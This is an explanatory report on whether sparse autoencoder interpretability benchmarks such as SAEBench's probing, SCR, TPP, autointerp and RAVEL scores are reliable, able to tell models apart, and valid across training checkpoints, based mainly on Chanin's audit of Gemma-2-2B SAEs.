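# Whether interpretability benchmarks can tell better models from worse ones across training

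## Background: sparse autoencoders and the scores used to rank them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model in a form people may be able to understand. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists from layer to layer. A single position in the list rarely represents a single concept, so interpretability researchers, who study how models produce their outputs, train SAEs to express each list as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. They hope each direction represents one concept, such as French text or female names.

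Researchers have proposed many SAE designs and use benchmark scores to choose between them. It is unclear whether the scores can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones, because there are no known correct answers to check them against. Researchers can instead save copies of an SAE during training (checkpoints), train the same design several times, and test whether the scores behave as a measure of quality should. Most of the evidence from such tests comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audited the field's standard suite of scores.

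### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and produces z, a longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. The function σ can be any function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a unit with its own direction in the decoder, and a latent "fires" on a token when its entry is above zero. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Training has to keep both the gap between x and x̂ and the number of active latents small. To limit the number of active latents, some designs penalize activity and others impose a hard cap.

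For example, suppose activations have two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, both b vectors are zero, and σ keeps the largest entry and sets the rest to zero. For the activation x = (3, 4.5), the three dot products are 3, 4.5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4. So z = (0, 0, 5.4), and the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09, with one active latent.

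A different SAE could have reproduced x exactly with two active latents, the first at 3 and the second at 4.5. This description is right if the language model represents two separate concepts that happened to appear together, while the earlier one is right if the model represents a single concept along (0.6, 0.8) and the remainder is noise. We can't tell which is right from the numbers alone. Real cases are also much bigger. An activation in Gemma-2-2B, the Google model behind most of the evidence on this subject, has 2,304 numbers, and SAEs for it have from about 4,000 to a million latents.

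SAE quality is hard to measure because no one labels the concepts that form inside a language model as it learns to predict text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) say there is so little evidence that SAE interpretations are valid because this ground truth is missing. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are quantities they can compute and expect to correlate with quality.

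The oldest proxy is the trade-off from the toy case, where lower error at a given L0 is better. An SAE can score well on it without explaining anything. With an unlimited dictionary, it could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1. Pressure for sparsity also causes feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some of the tokens it should cover. For example, a latent for "starts with S" might fire on most such tokens but not on "short", because a latent for "short" already covers that case and firing both would increase L0.

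### BatchTopK and Matryoshka

This report refers often to two SAE designs, TopK and BatchTopK. In TopK, the older design, exactly k latents may fire on every token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. With n tokens in the batch, it keeps the n × k largest activations across all tokens and zeroes the others, so the average is still k per token, but a token with more to represent can use more latents. In one SAE trained for the paper, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to over 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

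The Matryoshka design is a response to absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once, for example the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192, and all 32,768. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the dictionaries. The early latents must therefore reconstruct the input reasonably well without the later ones, which pushes them towards broad concepts. If an early latent for female names stopped firing on "Lily" because a later, specialised latent fired instead, the smaller dictionary would no longer represent "Lily" and the loss would go up. Overall reconstruction is slightly worse with this design. Matryoshka changes the loss and BatchTopK changes σ, so one SAE can use both.

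### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released a beta version of the benchmark suite *SAEBench* in December 2024 (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024). They released the full version in March 2025 and presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025). The fifteen authors include independent researchers and staff of Decode Research, University College London and Anthropic. They argued that most SAE work measured only reconstruction at a given sparsity, and that no single number would be an adequate replacement.

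Their suite has eight metrics. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x. Sparse probing and feature absorption test whether single latents match single concepts. Automated interpretation tests whether a plain-English description captures when a latent fires. The remaining four (unlearning, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL) test in different ways whether separate concepts are represented by separate latents. The team also trained over 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, covering seven designs, three dictionary sizes and six sparsity levels.

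Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that some of the metrics are noisy because they use few labelled concepts, that sparse probing in particular separates designs poorly, and that any weighting of the eight metrics into one score would be arbitrary. They also listed reproducibility as a requirement for every metric.

### How the scores are computed

Chanin audited five of the original eight metrics, plus a variant of sparse probing added to the suite later. He left out unlearning, which requires chat models, and absorption, which detects one fault rather than measuring general quality.

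Sparse probing starts from labelled text. Karvonen and colleagues made 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets: professional biographies, Amazon reviews, European Parliament proceedings, GitHub code and news stories. One task, for example, is to decide whether a biography belongs to an attorney.

1. Run 4,000 training texts through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text.
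2. Rank the latents by how far their average differs between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts, and keep the top k.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those k numbers alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 fresh texts.

Here k is the number of latents the classifier may use, usually 1, 2 or 5. It is unrelated to the k in BatchTopK. A high score at k = 1 means one latent is nearly enough to detect the concept. For comparison, a classifier that uses positions picked from Gemma-2-2B's raw activations, with no SAE, scores about 0.65.

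The later variant, sae-probes, works much like sparse probing but covers many more tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, some of them deliberately hard (such as whether a headline ran on the front page), to test whether classifiers built on SAE latents beat classifiers built on raw activations. The SAE classifiers generally did not, but the tasks were still a good way to compare one SAE with another, and a Python package, PyPI's *SAE Probes Benchmark*, now runs them on any SAE in a common format. The method also differs from sparse probing in two technical ways. Kantamneni and colleagues read the latents at the last token of the text, whereas sparse probing averages over all the tokens. Their classifier also has a penalty that drives small weights to zero. They chose the strength of the penalty separately for each task by cross-validation, which means repeatedly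 fitting the classifier on part of the training data, checking it on the rest, and keeping the best setting. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, while Chanin mostly reports plain accuracy.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) switches off latents to remove a bias from a classifier. It automates an earlier method in which a person chose the latents to delete. The classifier might, for example, be trained on biographies of professors and nurses.

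1. Build a biased training set that contains only male professors and female nurses, and train a linear classifier on it to tell the professions apart. It can succeed by picking up on gender.
2. Train a second classifier to detect gender, and rank the SAE's latents by how much each contributes to its output.
3. Set the top N of those latents to zero.
4. Test the first classifier on a balanced set with all four combinations of gender and profession.

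If the SAE keeps gender in a few latents of its own, step 3 leaves the classifier with little but profession to go on, and accuracy should rise. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A_biased and A_ablated are the first classifier's accuracies before and after step 3, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on fair data. If these accuracies were 0.60, 0.72 and 0.90, SCR would be 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4. The score is negative if the ablation lowers accuracy. The benchmark averages the score over four pairs of professions, where the unwanted signal is gender, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, where it is whether the review is positive.

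Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to data with no built-in bias. It takes five classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, and trains one classifier per class on the language model's activations. For each class, it zeroes the N latents that contribute most to that class's classifier and records how much accuracy each of the five classifiers loses.

TPP = (average loss for the targeted class) − (average loss for the other classes)

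If zeroing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 0.20 and that of the other four classifiers by 0.02 each, the contribution to the score is 0.18. The formula in the SAEBench paper, taken literally, gives the opposite sign, but the paper reports positive scores. As with SCR, the second dataset is Amazon reviews.

Both scores depend heavily on N, the number of latents switched off. SAEBench computes them at several values of N up to 500, and "top-10" means that N is ten. Karvonen and colleagues used top-20 for their main comparisons because a person could inspect about that many latents by hand, while Chanin treats top-10 as the canonical setting.

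Automated interpretation, or autointerp, uses a language model instead of a human reader to interpret latents. The procedure samples 1,000 latents at random from those that fire at all. For each one, the language model (GPT-4o-mini in SAEBench) sees passages on which the latent fires strongly and writes a short description. In a second call, the model sees only the description and fourteen new passages in shuffled order, four that activate the latent and ten chosen at random, and has to pick out the ones that activate it. The score is the fraction of passages it classifies correctly. A judge that picked nothing would be right on about ten of the fourteen, or 71%, so an autointerp score of 0.8 is only about nine percentage points above that baseline.

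RAVEL is the only one of the six that edits the text the language model generates. It uses entities with known attributes, such as cities with their country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates with their field, gender and country of birth. To change the country of Paris to Japan, for example, the procedure encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. It then decodes the edited version of Paris, puts it back into the language model and has the model complete sentences about the city. Ideally, the completions now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The "cause" score is how often the targeted attribute changes as intended, the "isolation" score is how often the other attributes stay the same, and the overall "disentangle" score is the mean of the two. Karvonen and colleagues put the practical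 ceiling for the overall score at 0.87, which they reached with a more powerful method that can search for its own directions.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between x and x̂, and computing it requires no labels, classifier or judge. Training minimises it more or less directly and it barely fluctuates, so it is a useful reference for how steady a score can be, but it is a poor guide to quality. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a LessWrong post on the research behind sae-probes, notes that newer designs had reduced reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity without doing noticeably better on probing under difficult conditions.

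### Reliability, discriminability and validity

People often call a benchmark "reliable" and mean three things at once. They come apart, and a score can have some without the others.

Most SAEBench metrics involve randomness in sampling texts, selecting latents or initializing a classifier. The evaluation seed is the number that fixes those random choices. A metric is reliable in the narrow sense if it gives the same model nearly the same score whatever the seed.

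A metric has discriminability when the differences between models' scores are large relative to the metric's noise. This depends on the panel, the set of SAEs being compared. A metric may easily separate two unrelated designs but be useless for choosing between two settings of the same design, which is the choice researchers face more often.

Validity means that a better model gets a better score.

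The first two criteria, reliability and discrimination, are not enough. Suppose a metric counts how many latents fire on the word "the" in one fixed page of text. It is perfectly reliable because the count is identical every time. It also discriminates, because a BatchTopK SAE with k = 100 would very likely get a higher count than one with k = 50 at checkpoint after checkpoint. But there is no reason to think that having more latents fire on "the" makes an SAE better or worse. Chanin makes the general point that any arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would pass both tests.

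Even a valid score cannot rank SAEs from a single run if it is too noisy, though averaging many runs may make it usable. Validity is the hardest of the three to establish, because checking it directly requires a set of SAEs whose quality is already known.

### Chanin's audit

Chanin runs three kinds of test to find out whether the SAEBench metrics can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. To test reliability, he scores one unchanged, publicly available SAE five times with different evaluation seeds, then does the same with three others. To test discriminability, he trains SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scores them at checkpoints during training. One panel has four deliberately different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at k = 50 and k = 100), and the other has four closely related Matryoshka variants, each trained three times from different starting points. To test validity, he uses artificial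 activations built from a known dictionary, so he can compute how good each SAE really is. This test excludes autointerp, which needs real text, and RAVEL, which needs a real language model. Chanin co-wrote SAEBench, where he worked on the absorption metric, and wrote the synthetic benchmark, SynthSAEBench, with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. His work on SAEBench makes his criticism of it easier to credit, if anything. His work on SynthSAEBench matters more, because the validity results rest on his own assumptions about what a language model's features look like. He has published the code and the trained SAEs, so others can rerun the tests.

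## Measuring how much a score varies on one unchanged model

Chanin's least compute-intensive test scores one unchanged SAE with several evaluation seeds, which requires no training. Because the SAE stays the same, any spread in the scores, called reseed noise, comes from the metric. If the gap between two SAEs' scores is small compared with this noise, a single evaluation of each isn't enough to tell which is better.

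Running SAEBench with its default settings doesn't reveal this noise. Karvonen and colleagues required reproducible metrics, so a second run with the same seed should return the same number. This doesn't show that the score is precise, because both runs make the same random choices. In the package documentation, PyPI's *SAE Bench*, the developers also advise keeping the batch size (how many texts the computer processes at once) constant across SAEs, because changing it can slightly change the result of some steps, such as training a mask.

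### Five seeds on four SAEs

Chanin's main test case is a public SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It has about 65,000 latents and takes Gemma-2-2B's layer 12 activations as input. It uses the JumpReLU design, in which each latent is active only above its own learned threshold. SAEBench normally saves the language model's activations to disk and reuses them, but Chanin turned this off to keep the five runs independent.

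He then repeated the test on three other public SAEs: a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, and SAEs with 32,000 latents for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. RAVEL ran only on the two Gemma SAEs, because SAEBench's version of it has Gemma-2-2B data built in. The whole test took about 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and cost about $30 in OpenAI fees for autointerp. Scoring the checkpoints for his discriminability test took 500 to 650 hours.

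These are the results for the 65,000-latent SAE. The second column, "variation", is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column is the smallest gap between two single evaluations that a researcher should take seriously.

| Metric | Variation | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.2% | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
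| RAVEL disentangle | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP top-500 | 2.8% | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR top-10 | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
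| TPP top-50 | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP top-10 | 39% | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

On one unchanged model, sae-probes scores vary by about 0.2% of their mean, while TPP scores vary by 16% to 39% when the metric switches off 2 to 20 latents.

The percentages can mislead in both directions, though. TPP's are high partly because its scores are close to zero. At top-2, the standard deviation is only 0.001, but the mean is 0.005. For other metrics, the percentages understate the variation because scores start from a high floor. An autointerp judge that picks nothing gets 71%, so a standard deviation of 0.004 is about 3% of the distance between that floor and the SAE's score. For sparse probing at k = 1, the classifier without an SAE scores about 0.65, so a standard deviation of 0.009 is about 12% of the distance from there to 0.722.

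The last column avoids this problem because it is in the metric's own units. For TPP top-10, the smallest reliable difference (calculated here from the standard deviation) is larger than the mean score, so even if a second SAE scored twice as high, the difference could still be noise.

Chanin concludes that single evaluations are reliable for "almost any plausible comparison" with sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and RAVEL disentangle. That seems too generous for sparse probing at k = 1, where two SAEs have to differ by 0.035 for a single evaluation to tell them apart. Sparse probing already separates designs poorly, and Karvonen and colleagues based their main analysis on k = 1, the noisiest of their three settings. SCR is more reliable than its percentages suggest. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka beat other designs by 30–40% on some metrics, including SCR. At top-20,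 their main setting, the threshold is about 0.031 on a mean of 0.263, or 12%, so reseed noise is unlikely to explain a 30–40% margin.

In the RAVEL rows, disentangle is the mean of cause and isolation. Its standard deviation is only 0.001, while theirs are 0.019 and 0.018. If cause and isolation varied independently, their mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, so they must move in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts. A likely reason is that the mask selects more latents in some runs than in others. Copying more latents from Tokyo to Paris changes the country more often, but also disturbs the language more often. The cancellation is weaker on the smaller Gemma SAE, but still visible.

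Chanin also compared his results with the SAEBench team's published scores for the 16,000-latent SAE. Eight of the nine were within 0.012 of the published scores. The ninth, SCR top-500, was 0.042 lower, which is unsurprising because its standard deviation on that SAE is 0.037.

### The smallest reliable difference

The threshold in the table comes from a standard t-test. Suppose each evaluation returns the SAE's true score plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent evaluations then has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. If σ were known exactly, the scores of two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ in only 5% of comparisons.

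But σ has to be estimated, and five scores give only a rough estimate, s. The t-distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number that depends on the sample size. For five scores (four degrees of freedom) the number is 2.776, which gives

|Δ|* = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

If two SAEs score 0.800 and 0.805 on sae-probes at k = 5, the gap of 0.005 is no reason to prefer the second, because s is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008. On SCR top-500, s is 0.022 and the threshold is about 0.09, so two equally good SAEs could easily score 0.35 and 0.42.

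The threshold only limits false alarms. If the real difference between two SAEs were exactly as large as the threshold, the measured gap would still fall below it about half the time, so a gap below the threshold doesn't show that two SAEs are equal. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each comparison separately. The seven designs in SAEBench make 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, we would still expect about one pair to pass the threshold by chance.

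The threshold may be too strict, because it assumes that the two SAEs have independent seeds, whereas the SAEBench defaults give them the same one. In sparse probing, both SAEs are then tested on the same texts, so an unusually easy set should raise both scores and partly cancel out in the difference. If the noise in the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would fall from 3.93s to about 2.78s. Chanin does not report the actual correlation.

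Karvonen and colleagues suggest a different way to guard against noise: training each design at several sparsity levels and checking that the improvement appears across them. If two designs are equally good and the noise is independent across six levels, there is a 1 in 32 chance that one of them beats the other at every level. A shared seed weakens this protection, because the same texts could happen to favour the same design at every level.

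### Averaging over several seeds

A researcher can lower the threshold by evaluating each SAE with several seeds and comparing the averages. With S seeds per SAE, the variance of each average falls from σ² to σ²/S. Chanin gives the new threshold as

|Δ|*_S = t × s × √(2/S)

where t is the value from the t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. He says this is roughly 1.6s for three seeds and 1.0s for five, but his formula gives larger numbers. This is the report's own arithmetic:

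- Three seeds: 2.776 × √(2/3) × s = 2.776 × 0.816 × s ≈ 2.27s
- Five seeds: 2.306 × √(2/5) × s = 2.306 × 0.632 × s ≈ 1.46s

Leaving out the √2 gives his figures, 2.776/√3 ≈ 1.60 and 2.306/√5 ≈ 1.03. Omitting it would be right if only one of the two averages were noisy. The single-evaluation thresholds in the table include the √2, so they are unaffected.

The error is large enough to change conclusions. For SCR top-500, using three seeds per SAE lowers the threshold to 0.050 by the formula, but the published multiplier gives 0.035. With the multiplier, a gap of 0.04 would count as real even though it falls below the correct threshold.

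With two seeds, there are only two degrees of freedom, so t is 4.303 and the threshold is 4.30s, higher than the 3.93s for a single seed. This happens because the single-seed threshold takes s from Chanin's five runs, while the formula for several seeds assumes that researchers estimate s from their own few scores. If they use Chanin's s instead, they can keep t at 2.776, and the thresholds are 2.78s for two seeds, 2.27s for three and 1.76s for five.

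With three seeds per SAE, the sae-probes threshold at k = 5 falls to about 0.0045, so the gap of 0.005 from the earlier example would just exceed it. PyPI lists 25 minutes of setup and 5 minutes per SAE for this metric on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. At that rate, three seeds for two SAEs would take under two hours, even with the setup repeated for every seed.

### Noise on other SAEs

All of these thresholds use the noise measured on one SAE. Chanin says the standard deviation differs by up to about a factor of two across his four SAEs, and recommends recalculating it for a particular SAE when precision matters. His own results contain much larger differences, as these standard deviations show:

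| Metric | Gemma, 65k latents | Gemma, 16k latents | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
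| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Some of the difference in s between SAEs is due to chance. With five scores, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times s, so chance alone may explain a twofold difference. It is a poor explanation for the difference on SCR top-500, where the same range puts σ at no more than about 0.020 for the Llama SAE and at least 0.036 for the GPT-2 SAE.

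A threshold measured on one SAE can therefore be badly wrong for another. If σ for the GPT-2 SAE really is 0.060, two equally good SAEs with that much noise would differ by more than the Gemma SAE's threshold of 0.086 in nearly a third of comparisons. The right threshold would be about 0.24, which is more than the GPT-2 SAE's mean score of 0.222. Borrowing a threshold is much safer for sae-probes and autointerp, because their noise is similar on all four SAEs.

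### Random and fixed latents in autointerp

Autointerp has two obvious sources of noise. Each run draws a new sample of 1,000 latents, and the language model that describes and judges them may answer differently between runs. To separate the two, Chanin ran a second version that used the same 1,000 latents every time.

On the 65,000-latent SAE, fixing the latents halved the standard deviation, from 0.004 to 0.002. This cut the variance to a quarter, so the choice of latents would account for about three quarters of it. That is plausible, because if individual latents' scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 of them would leave noise of 0.1/√1000 ≈ 0.003. But on the 16,000-latent SAE, fixing the latents left the standard deviation at 0.003, and on the other two it fell only from 0.003 to 0.002 and from 0.004 to 0.003. Estimates from five runs are too rough to show how much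 of the noise comes from the choice of latents.

Using the same latents in every run replaces an error that changes from run to run with one that stays the same, so it doesn't make the score more accurate. On the two Gemma SAEs, the fixed sample scored 0.007 and 0.009 higher than the average of the random samples, perhaps because its latents happened to be easier to describe.

The fixed list also can't be used to compare SAEs, because latent 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 500 in another. Matching latents by meaning would not fully solve this. Paulo and Belrose (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. The relevant noise for comparing SAEs is therefore the larger noise of the random version.

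### What reseeding leaves out

When reseed noise is small, a score is precise for one particular SAE, but not necessarily for the design behind it. Training that design again with a new training seed would produce a different SAE and possibly a different score.

The choice of datasets also stays fixed. A new evaluation seed can draw different biographies for the attorney task, but it can't add new tasks. If an SAE happens to represent professions well and chemistry badly, tasks about professions will overstate its overall quality on every seed.

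One way to estimate this uncertainty is to measure how much the score varies across datasets. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with SAEBench. Its error bars extend two standard errors either side of the mean, where the standard error is the standard deviation across datasets divided by the square root of the number of datasets. These error bars are informative for sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets. SCR and TPP use only two datasets each, and a 95% interval based on two datasets would need to extend 12.7 standard errors on each side instead of two.

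Error bars of this kind can also hide a real difference. Suppose one SAE scores 0.90 on an easy task and 0.60 on a hard one, and another scores 0.88 and 0.58. Their wide error bars overlap almost completely, but the first SAE is ahead by 0.02 on each task. When two SAEs are tested on the same datasets, it makes more sense to calculate the difference on each dataset and then measure how much those differences vary.

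## Following scores along a training run: do they improve?

Scoring one SAE repeatedly shows how noisy a metric is, but a low-noise metric can still measure something irrelevant. To check for that, researchers need SAEs they can already rank by quality. A training run provides an approximate ranking, because an SAE trained on a billion tokens should be better than the same SAE after a hundred million. If the later checkpoint scores lower, either the metric is responding to something other than quality or the SAE has got worse.

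One of Chanin's five requirements for a benchmark score is that it should increase throughout training, so he blames the metric when it doesn't. This assumes that more training makes a better SAE, which is plausible but has at least one known exception.

### The two panels

Chanin trained 16 SAEs for his two panels. The cross-architecture panel has four deliberately different SAEs, and the Matryoshka panel has four closely related variants.

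| | Cross-architecture panel | Matryoshka panel |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at k = 50 and k = 100 | Matryoshka at k = 100, with n = 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Training seeds per variant | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens per run | 1.5 billion | 300 million |
| Checkpoints per run | 28 | 11 |
| Warm-up cut | 100 million tokens | 60 million tokens |
| Training time per run (H100) | about 12 hours | about 3 hours |

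All 16 SAEs have 32,768 latents and take Gemma-2-2B's layer 12 activations as input, on text from The Pile, a large public collection.

The Matryoshka SAEs in the cross-architecture panel use three fixed nested dictionaries, of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. In the Matryoshka panel, the inner dictionaries change at every training step. The training code draws n random sizes between 64 and 32,768 and always adds the full dictionary. The draw is logarithmic, so a size between 64 and 128 is as likely as one between 16,384 and 32,768. Chanin based this scheme on his understanding of how Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, does it. A higher n covers the range of sizes more evenly at each step but slows training. All four variants train on nearly the same objective, so any difference in quality between them is probably small.

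### Choosing checkpoints

In the long runs, Chanin saved a checkpoint before training, three more in the first 50 million tokens, then one every 50 million tokens up to a billion and one every 100 million after that. The shorter runs have a checkpoint every 30 million tokens.

He leaves the untrained checkpoint out of every analysis, which is sensible because an untrained SAE has random weights, so almost any metric will jump between that checkpoint and the next. A straight line fitted through all the checkpoints would partly measure this jump and could slope upwards even if the score fell for the rest of the run. The warm-up cut has the same purpose, since scores can still be changing quickly in the first few tens of millions of tokens.

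The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, complicates comparisons late in the run. It is constant for the first four fifths of training and then falls steadily to zero. The last few checkpoints have therefore seen more tokens than the earlier ones, and their weights have also begun to settle as the learning rate falls. For the same reason, a checkpoint taken 300 million tokens into a long run isn't equivalent to an SAE that has finished a 300-million-token run.

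Training all 16 SAEs took about 84 hours on an H100. Scoring their 244 checkpoints on six benchmarks took 500 to 650 hours, or 2 to 2.7 hours per checkpoint. Anyone repeating this test with less compute should therefore score fewer checkpoints before cutting training runs. Scoring every second checkpoint would halve the scoring time and make a fitted slope only about 1.4 times as uncertain.

### Which scores rise and which fall

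On the cross-architecture panel, most scores improve through training for all four SAEs, as Chanin requires: reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL disentangle. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores stay nearly flat.

TPP and SCR are different. For each of them, Chanin fitted a straight line to the scores after the first 100 million tokens. These are the slopes, in score units per billion tokens:

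| Setting | TPP, BatchTopK k = 50 | TPP, BatchTopK k = 100 | TPP, Matryoshka k = 50 | TPP, Matryoshka k = 100 | SCR, BatchTopK k = 50 | SCR, BatchTopK k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | +0.039 | +0.016 | +0.037 | +0.019 | −0.040 | −0.019 |
| Top-5 | +0.057 | +0.048 | +0.025 | +0.054 | −0.028 | −0.030 |
| Top-10 | +0.010 | +0.028 | +0.025 | +0.039 | −0.065 | −0.033 |
| Top-20 | −0.017 | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.007 | −0.065 | −0.070 |
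| Top-50 | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.077 | −0.066 |
| Top-100 | −0.046 | −0.056 | −0.028 | −0.029 | −0.083 | −0.103 |
| Top-500 | −0.030 | −0.062 | −0.026 | −0.046 | −0.038 | −0.060 |

TPP rises for all four SAEs when the metric switches off ten latents or fewer, and falls for all four at 50 or more. SCR falls at every setting on both BatchTopK SAEs. On both Matryoshka SAEs, SCR falls at top-50 and above, and on the k = 50 Matryoshka SAE it also falls slightly at top-2 (−0.009). At top-10, the canonical setting, SCR falls only on the BatchTopK SAEs.

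The largest top-10 decline is 0.065 per billion tokens, so the fitted score drops by 0.065 × 1.4 ≈ 0.09 between 100 million and 1.5 billion tokens. That is about three times 0.031, the smallest reliable difference between two single evaluations of SCR top-10. A researcher who scored this SAE once at each end of the run would very likely conclude that 1.4 billion tokens of training had made it worse.

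A line fitted to many checkpoints can also detect changes too small to detect from a single pair of evaluations. For SCR top-10, the measured standard deviation from reseeding is 0.008. If reseed noise were the only source of error, a slope fitted to the 24 checkpoints from 100 million tokens onwards would have a standard error of about 0.004. Both BatchTopK declines at top-10 are many times larger. The same calculation for TPP gives standard errors of about 0.005 at top-10 and top-500, and 0.011 at top-50. The top-500 declines therefore look reliable, but the top-10 rise of 0.010 on BatchTopK k = 50 and the top-50 declines of 0.021 on the Matryoshka SAEs are only about two standard errors from zero. The true standard errors are probably larger, because scores also move between checkpoints for reasons other than reseed noise.

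Each of these four SAEs comes from a single training run, but some of the same trends appear in the Matryoshka panel, which is somewhat reassuring. Although its runs are shorter and noisier, TPP still rises at small top-N and falls at large top-N, and SCR again falls at large top-N.

Chanin says the top-500 declines imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. But the slopes start at 100 million tokens, so they show only that a long-trained SAE scores lower than a briefly trained one. In another of his tests, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics at top-10, so some training clearly helps at that setting.

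### Why SAEBench's own checkpoints looked better

Karvonen and colleagues had already followed SAEBench scores through training. When they announced the beta version, they reported that their metrics "consistently increase on average" during training, and that the number of tokens needed to reach a plateau varied a lot between metrics. For their later paper, they scored TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents at 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens (ReLU is the original design, which penalises activity instead of capping it). They found that many metrics had reached most of their final performance by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that, but warned that a small gain in a score might still be a large gain in practice.

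This doesn't necessarily conflict with Chanin's results. Four of those six checkpoints come before the point where his slopes begin, and one of them is the untrained SAE he leaves out. On this schedule, a score that rose sharply in the first 50 million tokens and then fell slowly over the next billion would look like an early plateau. The runs are also only a third as long as his, and an average over SAEs can rise while some of their scores fall. Closely spaced early checkpoints are useful for deciding when to stop training, but detecting a slow decline takes several checkpoints late in a long run.

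### Could the SAEs really be getting worse?

An SAE's training loss and reconstruction error fall as it trains, which is the reason to assume that it improves. But reconstruction is a poor guide to quality. In the beta announcement, Karvonen and colleagues mention in passing that feature absorption, a recognised fault, increases with training time.

This matters for SCR in particular. Suppose the latent for "female" no longer fires on some biographies because latents for particular female names have absorbed it. Switching off the "female" latent then has no effect on those biographies, so the classifier can still pick up gender from them. SCR would fall because the SAE had become worse at keeping gender in one place, which the metric is meant to detect.

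Chanin treats the declines as a fault of the metrics and doesn't propose a mechanism. But one of his results fits the absorption explanation, since SCR top-10 declines on the two BatchTopK SAEs and not on the two Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to prevent absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that a different pattern, the fall in SCR as dictionaries get larger, was due to absorption or to feature splitting, in which one latent breaks up into several narrower ones.

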